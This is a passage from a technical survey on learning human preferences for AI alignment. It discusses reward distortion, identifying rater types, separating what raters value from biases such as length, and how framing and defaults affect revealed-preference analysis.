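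Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the original model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model produces. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. Without a mismatch, it is $O(\beta)$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

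The two results are compatible because the exponential example requires an extreme mismatch between the comparison data and the original model's answers. C is worth almost 1 on average, so a trained policy that produced it even 1% of the time would achieve about a tenth of what A offers. If C appeared in nearly every comparison but the original model produced it once in a million answers, the logarithm of the ratio would be about 14. Developers who collect comparisons on their own model's recent answers should therefore be fairly safe from the exponential loss, but they cannot avoid the loss of about $\beta/2$.

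Knowing something about each user can reduce distortion. If developers could tell which users belong to the majority in the 60/40 example, they could give A to them and B to the others. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF to groups that developers name in advance, which may overlap. It proves that one policy can achieve the optimal bound for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the policy is free to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

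### What more comparisons can reveal

Win rates for several pairs can show that raters don't all share one reward function. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A single reward function would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. Three equal groups of raters with firm rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this cycle. But raters can also disagree without producing a cycle.

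If there are only a few types of people, win rates can reveal much more. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider two types of user, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, with no record of who made which comparison. They prove that the pooled win rates for five or more items almost always determine both types' preferences. Four items aren't enough because they give only six win rates for seven unknowns, namely three reward gaps for each type and how users are split between the types. Five items give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

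"Almost always" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this generic identifiability, whereas strict identifiability allows no exceptions other than swapping the names of the types. One exception is when both types want the same things, because the data then can't be used to estimate how many users belong to each. Types that differ only slightly are formally identifiable but would take a lot of data to tell apart. The result also assumes exactly two types, and real raters may not fall into a small number of types.

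Types are easier to separate when each person gives several labels. If each rater compared A with B twice, 86% of those in the divided population would give the same answer both times. In the other two populations in the first table, only about 50% would, provided that careless errors occur at random. Repeated comparisons can separate lasting differences from momentary errors but, like the self-consistency check on annotators, can't separate a lasting bias from an unusual taste.

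When each rater makes three comparisons with independent errors, Allman and colleagues' theorem applies again, with the rater's type in place of the true answer. If there are two types, and they differ on all three comparisons, developers can learn how common each type is and how often it chooses each option. From choice rates of 88.1% and 1.8%, developers could calculate gaps of 2 and −4 and see that B is better on average. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough in models where utility is a weighted sum of known features.

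Rankings help for the same reason, because all the comparisons within a ranking come from one person. Zhang and colleagues need only four items when users rank all of them or choose the best of three. Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

But the training method has to use this information. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and NLHF when each user supplies several comparisons, because both methods use only pooled win rates.

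### Absolute thresholds

Developers can also ask people to judge answers one at a time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the utility of an answer $y$ varies across people and occasions according to a normal distribution with mean $r(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. If the utilities of two answers are independent, the first beats the second with probability

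$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Their Proposition 1 says that comparisons cannot fully identify $r$ and $s$. Besides the usual added constant, the scale remains open, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no win rate.

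Proposition 2 says that two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, remove this ambiguity. Suppose we know the share of judgments that put an answer above each threshold, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Writing $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two equations, $r-\tau_k=s\,z_k$, with the solution

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the utility threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean utility is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 60% find it good, its mean utility is about 2 and the standard deviation is about 4. Fewer people find the second answer acceptable, but under this model it has the higher average utility.

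That conclusion relies heavily on the normal distribution, because the two shares don't show how much the people above "good" like the answer or how much those below "acceptable" dislike it. It also requires the thresholds to mean the same thing to everyone. If people agree completely about an answer but differ in strictness, the formula will count that difference as disagreement about the answer.

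Fang and colleagues' method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets, but the threshold labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The researchers calculated each label from a single score per answer, which contains no direct information about how much people disagree. The experiments therefore support using the method to train reward models, but they don't show that human thresholds are stable enough to identify average utility.

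### Whose units?

All of these methods add up different people's utilities, so they need a common unit. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one by assuming that everyone is equally consistent. A utility gap of 1 then means that a person chooses the better option 73% of the time. But the minority in the 60/40 example may choose more consistently without caring more than anyone else. If one of their units is worth $w$ of the majority's, the average utility of A minus B is $1.2-1.6w$, so B is better only if $w$ is above 0.75. We can't learn $w$ from comparisons, because they don't separate the scale of a person's utilities from their consistency. This ambiguity is usually harmless with only one person, but here the best answer depends on $w$.

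Ratings don't show whether one person cares more than another either. Zhang and colleagues describe one user who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates the same films 7, 8 and 9. The first may care three times as much about the choice, or may just use more of the scale. Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment measures average utility by people's ratings, so it treats one person's point as equal to another's. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would also give a common unit, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

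Another option is to avoid adding utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities together, favours the first answer because $2\times2$ is more than $3\times1$. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies both products by 10, so this rule doesn't need a common unit. But it depends on where each person's zero is. Adding 10 to both utilities of the person who gets 1 from the second answer leaves that person's comparisons unchanged, but the products become $2\times12=24$ and $3\times11=33$, so the second answer wins.

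## Can what raters value be separated from what merely sways them?

Disagreement between raters makes their pooled feedback harder to interpret, but it might also help expose their biases. If all raters like accuracy but only some like padding, a learner could guess that accuracy is what they value. But it first has to find out which features of an answer the raters respond to, because these aren't given in advance.

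Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden factors behind data such as text or images, and to learn how those factors influence one another. The factors behind an answer might include its accuracy, clarity and amount of padding. Each affects many words, and none can be measured from a single word.

### Why the factors are hard to find

Suppose that answers vary in accuracy, $z_1$, and padding, $z_2$. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner doesn't see either factor, only measurements that mix them. Now define two other factors by rotating the first two through 45 degrees:

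$$u=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$, so normal variables like these are independent. Therefore $u$ and $v$ fit the data exactly as well as accuracy and padding do. A learner that used $u$ as its measure of quality would reward padding as much as accuracy.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that this rotation problem is decades old, and that it disappears if the factors are not normally distributed and the measurements are weighted sums of them. For example, suppose accuracy and padding are each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Then $u$ is largest only when both are 1, which makes $v$ 0. Knowing $u$ therefore tells us something about $v$, so the rotated factors are not independent and the learner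 can reject them.

But a text is not a weighted sum of its accuracy and its padding. If the factors can combine in any smooth and reversible way, the rotation problem returns, regardless of their distributions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes reshaping each factor to follow a normal distribution, rotating, and then undoing the reshaping. The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each is a mixture of both old factors. Hyvarinen and Pajunen prove in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that without limits on how the factors combine, there are always infinitely many solutions.

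Another construction, published by Georges Darmois in the 1950s, shows that requiring the hidden factors to be independent does little to identify them. It starts with any measured property of the answers, such as word count. It then takes a second property, such as the number of technical terms, and calculates each answer's percentile among answers with the same word count. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every word count, so they are independent of it. Word count therefore qualifies as one of the hidden factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, because any other observed variable would qualify too if we started with it instead.

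### Why a second environment helps

Suppose the learner also has answers from a second website, where the variance of accuracy is 4 and the variance of padding is still 1. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ there is $(4-1)/2=1.5$, and their correlation is 0.6. The learner can reject $u$ and $v$ because they are correlated on the second website, while accuracy and padding are independent on both.

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the general principle in the same way. The factors must be independent in every environment, so each new environment adds constraints that a false solution has to satisfy. But the factors must change by different amounts. If the variance of padding had also risen to 4, $u$ and $v$ would have remained independent. Their simplest proof requires more environments than factors.

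Other kinds of data can replace new environments. Comparing two versions of the same answer in different styles shows which factors stay the same when the style changes. An intervention, such as adding padding, shows which factors it changes.

These methods find the factors behind a text but don't label them, and even in the best case the factors' order, signs and scales remain unknown. More importantly, a list of the factors doesn't show which ones people value.

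### When the spurious factor has a measured stand-in

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They want to separate spurious factors, which sway raters but aren't part of what raters value, from everything else. Their first theorem assumes that the learner has a measured proxy for the spurious factors, such as word count for padding.

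The theorem classes any factor that is statistically related to the stand-in, word count, as spurious and the rest as "bias-free". The learner looks for features of the text whose distribution is the same at every word count. Accuracy passes this test, but if padding averages 1 higher in long answers than in short ones, accuracy plus a tenth of padding fails, because its average is 0.1 higher in long answers.

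For this to work, the text must determine all its factors, and every combination of factors must be possible at every word count. The learner must also fit a model of the right form. Finally, the stand-in must have enough influence that the probability of any event that depends on padding, such as "padding is high" or "padding is high and accuracy is low", differs between at least two word counts.

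The proof is by contradiction. By construction, the features the learner finds have the same distribution at every word count. If they depended on padding, some event defined by them would too, and by the last assumption its probability would change with word count, which contradicts the construction.

Under these conditions, the learner recovers the bias-free factors as a group. If these are accuracy and clarity, for example, it may find their sum and difference instead, but a flexible reward model can use either pair. The factors may also influence one another.

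Ng and colleagues say that two values of the stand-in are enough, but their assumption is much harder to satisfy than this suggests. Suppose padding is unrelated to accuracy and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 in short answers and around 1 in long ones. The squared distance of padding from 0.5 then has the same distribution in both groups. A learner could add this squared distance to accuracy, and the sum would pass the test even though it depends on padding. A third word count would reveal this mixture if, for example, padding there is centred on 2, because the squared distance would then average 3.25 instead of 1.25. But when factors are continuous, for any two word counts some event that depends on padding is equally likely at both, so the assumption can't strictly hold with only two, and a wide range of word counts is much safer.

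A more basic limitation is that the theorem uses no human feedback, so the learner would sort the factors the same way even if people loved padding and hated accuracy. If thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is related to word count, and the method discards it along with the padding. But a bias towards a confident tone stays in the bias-free group if tone is unrelated to length.

In practice, reducing the influence of length risks losing thoroughness. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues on two other methods, balancing the lengths in the training data and scoring length separately. Each lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

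### When nobody has measured the spurious factor

The second theorem of Ng and colleagues needs no stand-in, but it uses ratings from several people. Each person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of some of the factors, plus independent noise. Different people may use different factors, and the aim is to recover the factors that everyone uses.

The theorem makes four assumptions about variation:

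1. Different rewards produce different distributions of ratings. This is true, for example, if the noise follows a normal distribution around the reward.
2. The answers vary enough. With five factors, there must be five answers such that none has a list of factor values that is a weighted sum of the others' lists. Accuracy and clarity can't always rise and fall together.
3. The raters vary enough in the same sense, so that five factors require five raters with independent lists of weights.
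4. Raters who use the same factors weigh them in varied ways. If they all gave accuracy exactly twice the weight of clarity, this assumption would fail.

The first three assumptions determine the factors only up to a linear mixture, which still allows the rotation from accuracy and padding to $u$ and $v$. To rule out harmful mixtures, the learner looks for an explanation in which no rater uses more factors than they really do, and all raters share no more factors than they really do.

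The paper illustrates this with two raters and five factors. Ng and colleagues only number the factors, so the names below are just one way to read the example:

| Factor | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$, padding | uses it | ignores it |
| $Z_2$, flattery | uses it | ignores it |
| $Z_3$, accuracy | uses it | uses it |
| $Z_4$, clarity | uses it | uses it |
| $Z_5$, confident tone | ignores it | uses it |

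The shared factors are accuracy and clarity. Suppose the learner replaces accuracy with a single factor, accuracy plus padding. To reproduce the second rater's rewards, it then has to subtract the padding, so it needs four factors for a rater who uses only three. The limit on the number of factors rules this out.

The learner can replace padding with padding plus accuracy, because the first rater already uses both. It may therefore never identify padding exactly, but it can keep padding out of the shared group. It may also mix accuracy with clarity, so it recovers those two only as a group.

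Two individual raters are not enough, however, because the learner could invent one factor equal to the first rater's whole reward and another equal to the second's. Each rater would then use only one factor, and they would share none. The fourth assumption rules this out. It comes from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which studies a system that learns many tasks at once. Ng and colleagues treat each rater as a task.

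Lachapelle and colleagues assume infinitely many tasks and point out that a finite set of weights violates this assumption. The example therefore makes more sense if each of the two types of rater has a great many members, who weigh the same factors differently. One can hope that a large but finite number of raters would come close to the theorem's result, but the theorem doesn't establish how many are enough.

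The theorem also assumes that the learner sees a numerical reward from each rater, whereas RLHF usually collects comparisons, often only a few from each person. And it requires the learner to know how many factors each rater uses. In practice, Lachapelle and colleagues replace limits on the number of factors with a penalty for using many, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. The usual method is to pick the size that gives the best predictions on new data, but they warn that this doesn't help here because wrong factors can predict equally well.

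### What all raters have in common

The second theorem does not establish that the shared factors are the valued ones. Corollary 1 of Ng and colleagues adds two conditions that make this true: every rater uses all the valued factors, and no spurious factor is common to all raters. The first condition ensures that every valued factor is shared, and the second ensures that every shared factor is valued, so the two groups are the same.

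Small changes to the example show what happens when one of the conditions fails:

| Change to the example | Factors that all raters use | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | accuracy, clarity | The learner finds the valued factors |
| The second rater also likes padding | accuracy, clarity, padding | Padding counts as a value |
| The second rater doesn't notice clarity | accuracy | Clarity counts as a bias |
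| A third rater flips coins | none | Nothing counts as a value |

The second line is the most worrying. If every rater prefers longer answers, the data give the learner no reason to treat padding differently from accuracy. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could distinguish a spurious factor that all raters use from a genuine one.

Having raters who are biased to different degrees doesn't help. Infinitely many raters whose bonuses for padding were spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 could satisfy all four assumptions about variation, and padding would still be a shared factor. The corollary needs some raters whose bonus is exactly zero, which is a strong requirement when the bias comes from something most people do, such as treating length as a sign of effort.

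Recruiting more diverse raters makes such immune raters easier to find. But each new rater can only remove factors from the shared set, including valued ones. If only people who need a screen reader notice whether a website works with one, accessibility is not a shared factor, so the method treats it like padding. The students who needed to know about the Pell Grant would have the same problem.

The assumption that people value what they all respond to is therefore normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since the ratings can't establish it.

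Even if the learner finds the right factors, it still has to learn their weights from the biased comparisons. Suppose accuracy and clarity each deserve a weight of 1, but raters also give a bonus of 0.5 per hundred words. If each extra point of accuracy tends to come with a hundred extra words, while clarity is unrelated to length, a reward model whose only inputs are accuracy and clarity will give accuracy a weight of about 1.5, because leaving length out of the inputs doesn't remove its influence on the labels. The reward model can then score an accurate but confusing answer above a clearer one that people actually value more.

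### Removing a bias that researchers planted

Ng and colleagues report experiments only for the case with a measured stand-in, so they test the first theorem but not the second or its corollary.

The most direct test used artificial data with known factors and a stand-in that took two values, with 20,000 samples for each value. The true bias-free factors and the recovered ones predicted each other with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.83. The researchers attribute the shortfall from 1 to limited data and imperfect training. The ambiguity that remains when the stand-in takes only two values could also have contributed.

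Two further tests used text. In the first, a user asks a question and suggests an answer. The preferred response is the correct one, but the researchers often added "Yes, you are right." to it in the training data when the user's suggestion was correct. They less often added the phrase to the wrong response when the suggestion was incorrect. A reward model could therefore learn to like the phrase itself. The second test used shoe reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then weakened or reversed these associations in the test data and recorded each model's lowest accuracy:

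| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Ng and colleagues | 63% | 60% |
| Existing method that penalises reliance on the known cue | 54% | 34% |
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The standard model scored 31%, well below chance, because it had learned an association that was reversed in the test. The new method did much better at 60%, but that is still not far above chance.

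These results suggest that the method can reduce reliance on a known cue. But the researchers chose the cue, gave the method information about it, and knew which answers were correct. The tests therefore don't show that the method can find an unknown bias in human judgments.

### Keeping whatever predicts preferences

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, CausalRM, that needs neither a stand-in nor several raters. It splits a language model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Training penalizes unnecessary information in the causal part. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training alters that part to make the predictions fail. Together, the two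 parts must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

On mathematics problems, CausalRM identified the preferred answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the best alternative. On problems from other datasets, it did so 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0%. Its average score for preferred answers hardly changed with their length.

In another test, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, they added it to 30% of both. The table shows how far accuracy fell relative to the same type of model trained on unaltered data, averaged over the two standard test sets:

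| Reward model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard | −11.4 |
| InfoRM, which also limits how much information the reward can use | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | −1.7 |

The split does not obviously explain this result, because the phrase predicted which answer was preferred in training, and the method pushes whatever predicts preferences out of the non-causal part. InfoRM has no such split, yet it avoided most of the standard model's loss, which suggests that limiting the information explains much of the result.

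For the same reason, the method gives no guarantee against biases that raters have. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the training objective favours keeping it in the causal part. Yang and colleagues describe spurious features as not causally related to human labels. This description fits a phrase that researchers add after raters have chosen, but not a feature that influenced the choice.

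### Confounding and missing combinations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to ask a different question: when does a record of past choices show how people would choose between other answers? They treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. Three assumptions allow the learner to read causal effects from the data:

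- The recorded choice is the one the person would make if given that prompt and those answers.
- There is no confounding, so which prompts and answers people see is unrelated to their preferences.
- Every relevant combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The second assumption often fails because users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts prefer the technical answer to any medical question 80% of the time, and other users 20% of the time. If experts ask 90% of the specialised questions, the technical answer wins $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of comparisons on them. A learner may infer that specialised questions call for technical language, even though a patient who asks one would still prefer the plain answer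 80% of the time. Assigning prompts to raters at random, or recording who is an expert, would reveal that the preference depends on the rater rather than the question.

The third assumption can't hold literally, because nobody can collect comparisons of all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a few features of the prompt and answers determine people's choices, and require only that every combination of those features can occur. If complete answers are never short, for example, no amount of data will show how people weigh completeness against brevity.

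Even when all combinations occur, strong correlations make learning harder. In one experiment, they created labels from a known reward that gave a weight of 1/4 to truthfulness and 3/4 to following instructions. They varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data, then tested the reward models on new data where the correlation was either the same or negative:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
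|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem hardly shows up in accuracy on familiar data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the decline comes from limited data, since unlimited data would still identify the weights. In the full dataset, the correlation was 0.63.

They also studied what happens when confounding leaves some combinations of rater goal and prompt type out of the training data. Some raters judged helpfulness and mostly wrote ordinary requests, while others judged harmlessness and mostly wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The models received each rater's goal as an input. When the goal completely determined the type of prompt, all three models scored just under 55% on the missing combinations, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to a harmful prompt. The models improved as the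 training data included more of these combinations, and the model trained to ignore the type of prompt improved most.

### What an experiment on length can show

The best way to avoid confounding is a randomised experiment. To measure the effect of length, researchers could take pairs of answers, randomly pick one answer in each pair to make longer, and see how raters' choices change.

Changing length alone is hard, though. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated new outputs with the lengths reversed and collected 300 more judgments from 12 annotators. They concluded that this still doesn't separate length bias from quality, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed quality in other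 ways.

Suppose that someone overcomes these difficulties. In a perfect experiment with unlimited data, raters choose between two equally good answers 50% of the time. When one is 200 words longer and otherwise the same, they choose it 62% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the extra words add 0.5 to whatever drives the choices. This result rules out one explanation of why longer answers win, but leaves two others:

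| Why longer answers win | Effect of adding length alone | Should the reward include length? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers happen to be longer | None | No |
| People find a slower explanation easier to follow | Longer answer wins more often | Yes |
| People mistake length for effort | Longer answer wins more often | No |

The first explanation is about a correlation in the data, a problem that randomisation solves. In the other two, length affects which answer people choose. These two differ on whether it should, but the experiment measures only how large the effect is.

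The same is true of the reward differences that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show how to identify. If their assumptions hold, these differences predict how people would choose between answers that nobody has compared yet, including any choices they would make because they mistake length for effort.

A follow-up experiment could test whether the longer answer helps readers solve a problem, or whether they still choose it after learning that the extra words add nothing. Either result would be useful, but treating it as evidence of what people value requires assuming, for example, that they care more about solving the problem than about enjoying the explanation, or that their informed choice reflects what they want better than their first choice did.

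## What is gained by changing the conditions under which people choose?

An experiment can measure how strongly a response's length sways raters, but not whether it should affect their ratings. Economists who study inconsistent choice try to avoid the question of what should matter by varying the frame, such as the order of the options or the default, because the frame plainly shouldn't. If people choose differently when only the frame changes, some of them must be choosing something other than what they want.

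This reasoning assumes that the change affects what people choose but not what they want, which is called an exclusion assumption. A second frame is informative because the same objective should lead to the same behaviour in both frames, whereas a second environment was informative, with a correct rater model, because the same objective leads to different behaviour there.

### Keeping only what no frame contradicts

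Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest deciding what counts as a frame by imagining that somebody else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option. The moment at which the person decides belongs to the frame, because it would no longer be part of the situation.

Their criterion ranks $x$ above $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer. The cake eater plans in the morning to eat salad but chooses cake in the evening, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. Disregarding the evening choices would rank salad above cake, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that the choices themselves can't justify doing so. Some people will think the morning choice is wiser because it is free of temptation, while others will favor the evening choice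 because they think nobody appreciates cake properly until it is in front of them.

The rankings that remain never form a circle. If pizza ranked above pasta, pasta above risotto and risotto above pizza, the person couldn't choose any dish from a menu with all three, because each would be ruled out by another. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their criterion ranks every pair ranked by any other criterion that never overrules a person's choices.

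How many pairs of options remain unranked depends on how strongly frames affect choice. Suppose that seeing an irrelevant number beforehand can move the weight a person gives to comfort, relative to speed, anywhere between 1 and 2. A car with 3 more units of speed and 1 less of comfort than another is better at every weight in this range. With only 1.5 more units of speed, it is better at a weight of 1 and worse at a weight of 2, so the criterion doesn't rank the two cars. As the range shrinks, the criterion ranks more pairs and approaches ordinary revealed preference.

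Bernheim and Rangel think a person's choices can guide a planner simply because they are that person's choices, not because they reveal something else, and they don't claim to recover a true objective. They therefore don't have to say which choices are mistakes, but a helper can't use their approach to decide whether to hide the cake.

### Specifying the mistake

We can infer more about people's preferences if we model how they go wrong. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) assume that a person has a stable ranking of the options and picks the best one they notice. Without further assumptions, any choice would fit any ranking, because the person might have overlooked everything else. They therefore also assume that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change what the person notices. For example, someone who reads only the first page of search results won't react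 when a link disappears from the fifth.

Now suppose the person chooses $x$, and their choice changes when $y$ is removed. They must have noticed $y$, since otherwise removing it would have made no difference. They still chose $x$, so they prefer $x$ to $y$.

Masatlioglu and colleagues show that this method and Bernheim and Rangel's can give opposite rankings. Take a diner who makes these choices:

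| On the menu | Diner's choice |
|---|---|
| Risotto, salad | Salad |
| Risotto, pasta, salad | Risotto |
| Risotto, pasta | Risotto |
| Risotto, pasta, pizza | Pasta |
| Risotto, pizza | Pizza |

Removing pasta from the second menu changes the choice from risotto to salad, so the diner had noticed the pasta and prefers risotto to it. Removing pizza from the fourth menu changes the choice from pasta to risotto, so the diner prefers pasta to pizza. The diner must therefore prefer risotto to pizza. But on these menus the diner never orders risotto when pizza is available, so pizza is better than risotto by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion.

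The attention model can explain the whole table. The diner likes risotto best, then pasta, pizza and salad, but notices the risotto only when pasta is listed next to it and no large photograph of a pizza distracts them. If that is what happened, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gets the ranking backwards. However, the choices don't prove this explanation, because the diner's appetite for risotto might really depend on what else is on the menu, in which case there would be no stable ranking to recover. Masatlioglu and colleagues add that Bernheim and Rangel would take the inattention into account if they knew about it.

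### Consistent choices can reveal less

The attention model can't be used to infer the preferences of people who choose consistently. If removing an unchosen option never changes someone's choice, they may never have noticed any option except the one they took.

In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) examine four models in which people first narrow down the options and then pick the best one left. They applied the models to experimental data with 45 possible comparisons between options. Ordinary revealed preference, which assumes that people consider every option, established a preference in 63% of the comparisons on average, while the most informative of the four models did so in 2%. Adding the assumption that people always consider at least two options made far more difference than the choice of model, raising the figure to about 20% whichever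 model was used.

In data on whole populations, differences in attention can also look like differences in taste. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) studies shoppers who all value a product equally but ignore it if its price is above a personal limit. Patel proves that this model can reproduce any choice data generated by a standard model in which attentive shoppers value the product differently and the price doesn't change how they value money.

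The two models give different estimates of how much a price rise hurts shoppers. Suppose 60% of shoppers buy at a price of 3, 40% buy at 5 and nobody buys at 10. If tastes differ, the 20% who stop buying when the price rises from 3 to 5 value the product at 5 or less, so each loses at most 2. If only attention differs, everyone values the product at 10, and each of these shoppers loses 7 by no longer noticing it. Patel shows that losses from a price rise are always at least as large under the attention model as under the taste model.

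Sometimes the data can at least show that a combination of assumptions is wrong. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) lets both tastes and attention vary. It assumes that the mix of tastes in the population doesn't depend on the menu, and that adding options to the menu never makes people with the same tastes more likely to consider exactly a particular set of options. Either assumption alone is compatible with any choice data, but some patterns of choice are incompatible with the two combined.

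### When each person chooses only once

Applying Bernheim and Rangel's criterion to individuals requires seeing the same person choose under different frames, which most datasets don't allow. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what can be learned when each person chooses once, under one frame.

Suppose an app can give short or detailed answers, and its developers randomly make one of these the default for each new user. When short answers are the default, 80% of users choose them. When detailed answers are the default, 50% choose short ones. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

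1. The default doesn't change which kind of answer a user wants.
2. Which default a user gets is unrelated to how they would choose under either one. Random assignment ensures this.
3. Users who would make the same choice under both defaults want what they choose.
4. Defaults only attract, so nobody chooses short answers only when they are *not* the default.

By the fourth assumption, anyone who rejects the default would make the same choice under the other default. So the 50% who choose short answers when detailed ones are the default would always choose short answers, and the 20% who choose detailed answers when short ones are the default would always choose detailed answers. The other 30% follow the default. The developers don't know who is in this group, but they know how large it is.

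So 70% of users choose consistently, and by the third assumption, 71% of them (50 out of every 70) prefer short answers. We don't know what the other 30%, who follow the default, prefer. The share of all users who prefer short answers is therefore between 50%, if none of that 30% do, and 80%, if all of them do.

The share of users who prefer short answers is exactly 71% if people's consistency in choosing is unrelated to what they prefer, but that assumption may well be false. Changing a setting takes effort, so people with mild preferences are more likely to keep the default. If users who like short answers tend to have milder preferences than those who like detailed ones, a larger fraction of them will keep the default, and the true share will be above 71%.

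Without the fourth assumption, the share of users who prefer short answers could be anything from 30% to 100%. Suppose 20% of users always reject the default, 50% follow it, and 30% always choose short answers. The app's developers would see the same 80% and 50%. If the users who reject the default and those who follow it all want detailed answers, only 30% of users prefer short ones, even though at least half choose them under either default.

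### Learning about the people who follow the default

Goldin and Reck suggest also varying how easily the frame sways people. Suppose the developers remind a random half of users that they can change the setting. Among the reminded users, 74% choose short answers when they are the default and 54% when they are not. By the same reasoning, 54% always choose short answers, 26% always choose detailed ones and 20% follow the default.

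The reminder turned 10% of users from followers into consistent choosers. Of these, 40% prefer short answers, compared with 71% of those who chose consistently without it. The possible range for the share of all users who prefer short answers narrows to between 54% and 74%. If the remaining followers resemble those whom the reminder affected, the share is 62%, so 71% was an overestimate. This calculation needs another exclusion assumption, that the reminder doesn't change what users want, and it also assumes that the reminder makes nobody less consistent.

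Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large US company that changed the default for its pension plan in 1998. Of the employees hired when they had to sign up, 49% joined. Of those hired when they had to opt out, 86% did. The conclusions about how many employees wanted to join depend on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| The first three | 35% to 100% |
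| All four | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and consistency is unrelated to preference | 78% |
| All four, and consistency is unrelated to preference among people of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| All four, and people reject the default only when enough is at stake for them | 69% |

The third line is doubtful because groups of employees who chose more consistently also had a stronger preference for joining. The last two lines rest on different assumptions about why people follow defaults, but both imply that a clear majority wanted to join.

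The first assumption would fail if employees treated the default as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely. If employees took the default as advice, one would expect those hired under the old policy to move their contributions to the new default rate, but they didn't.

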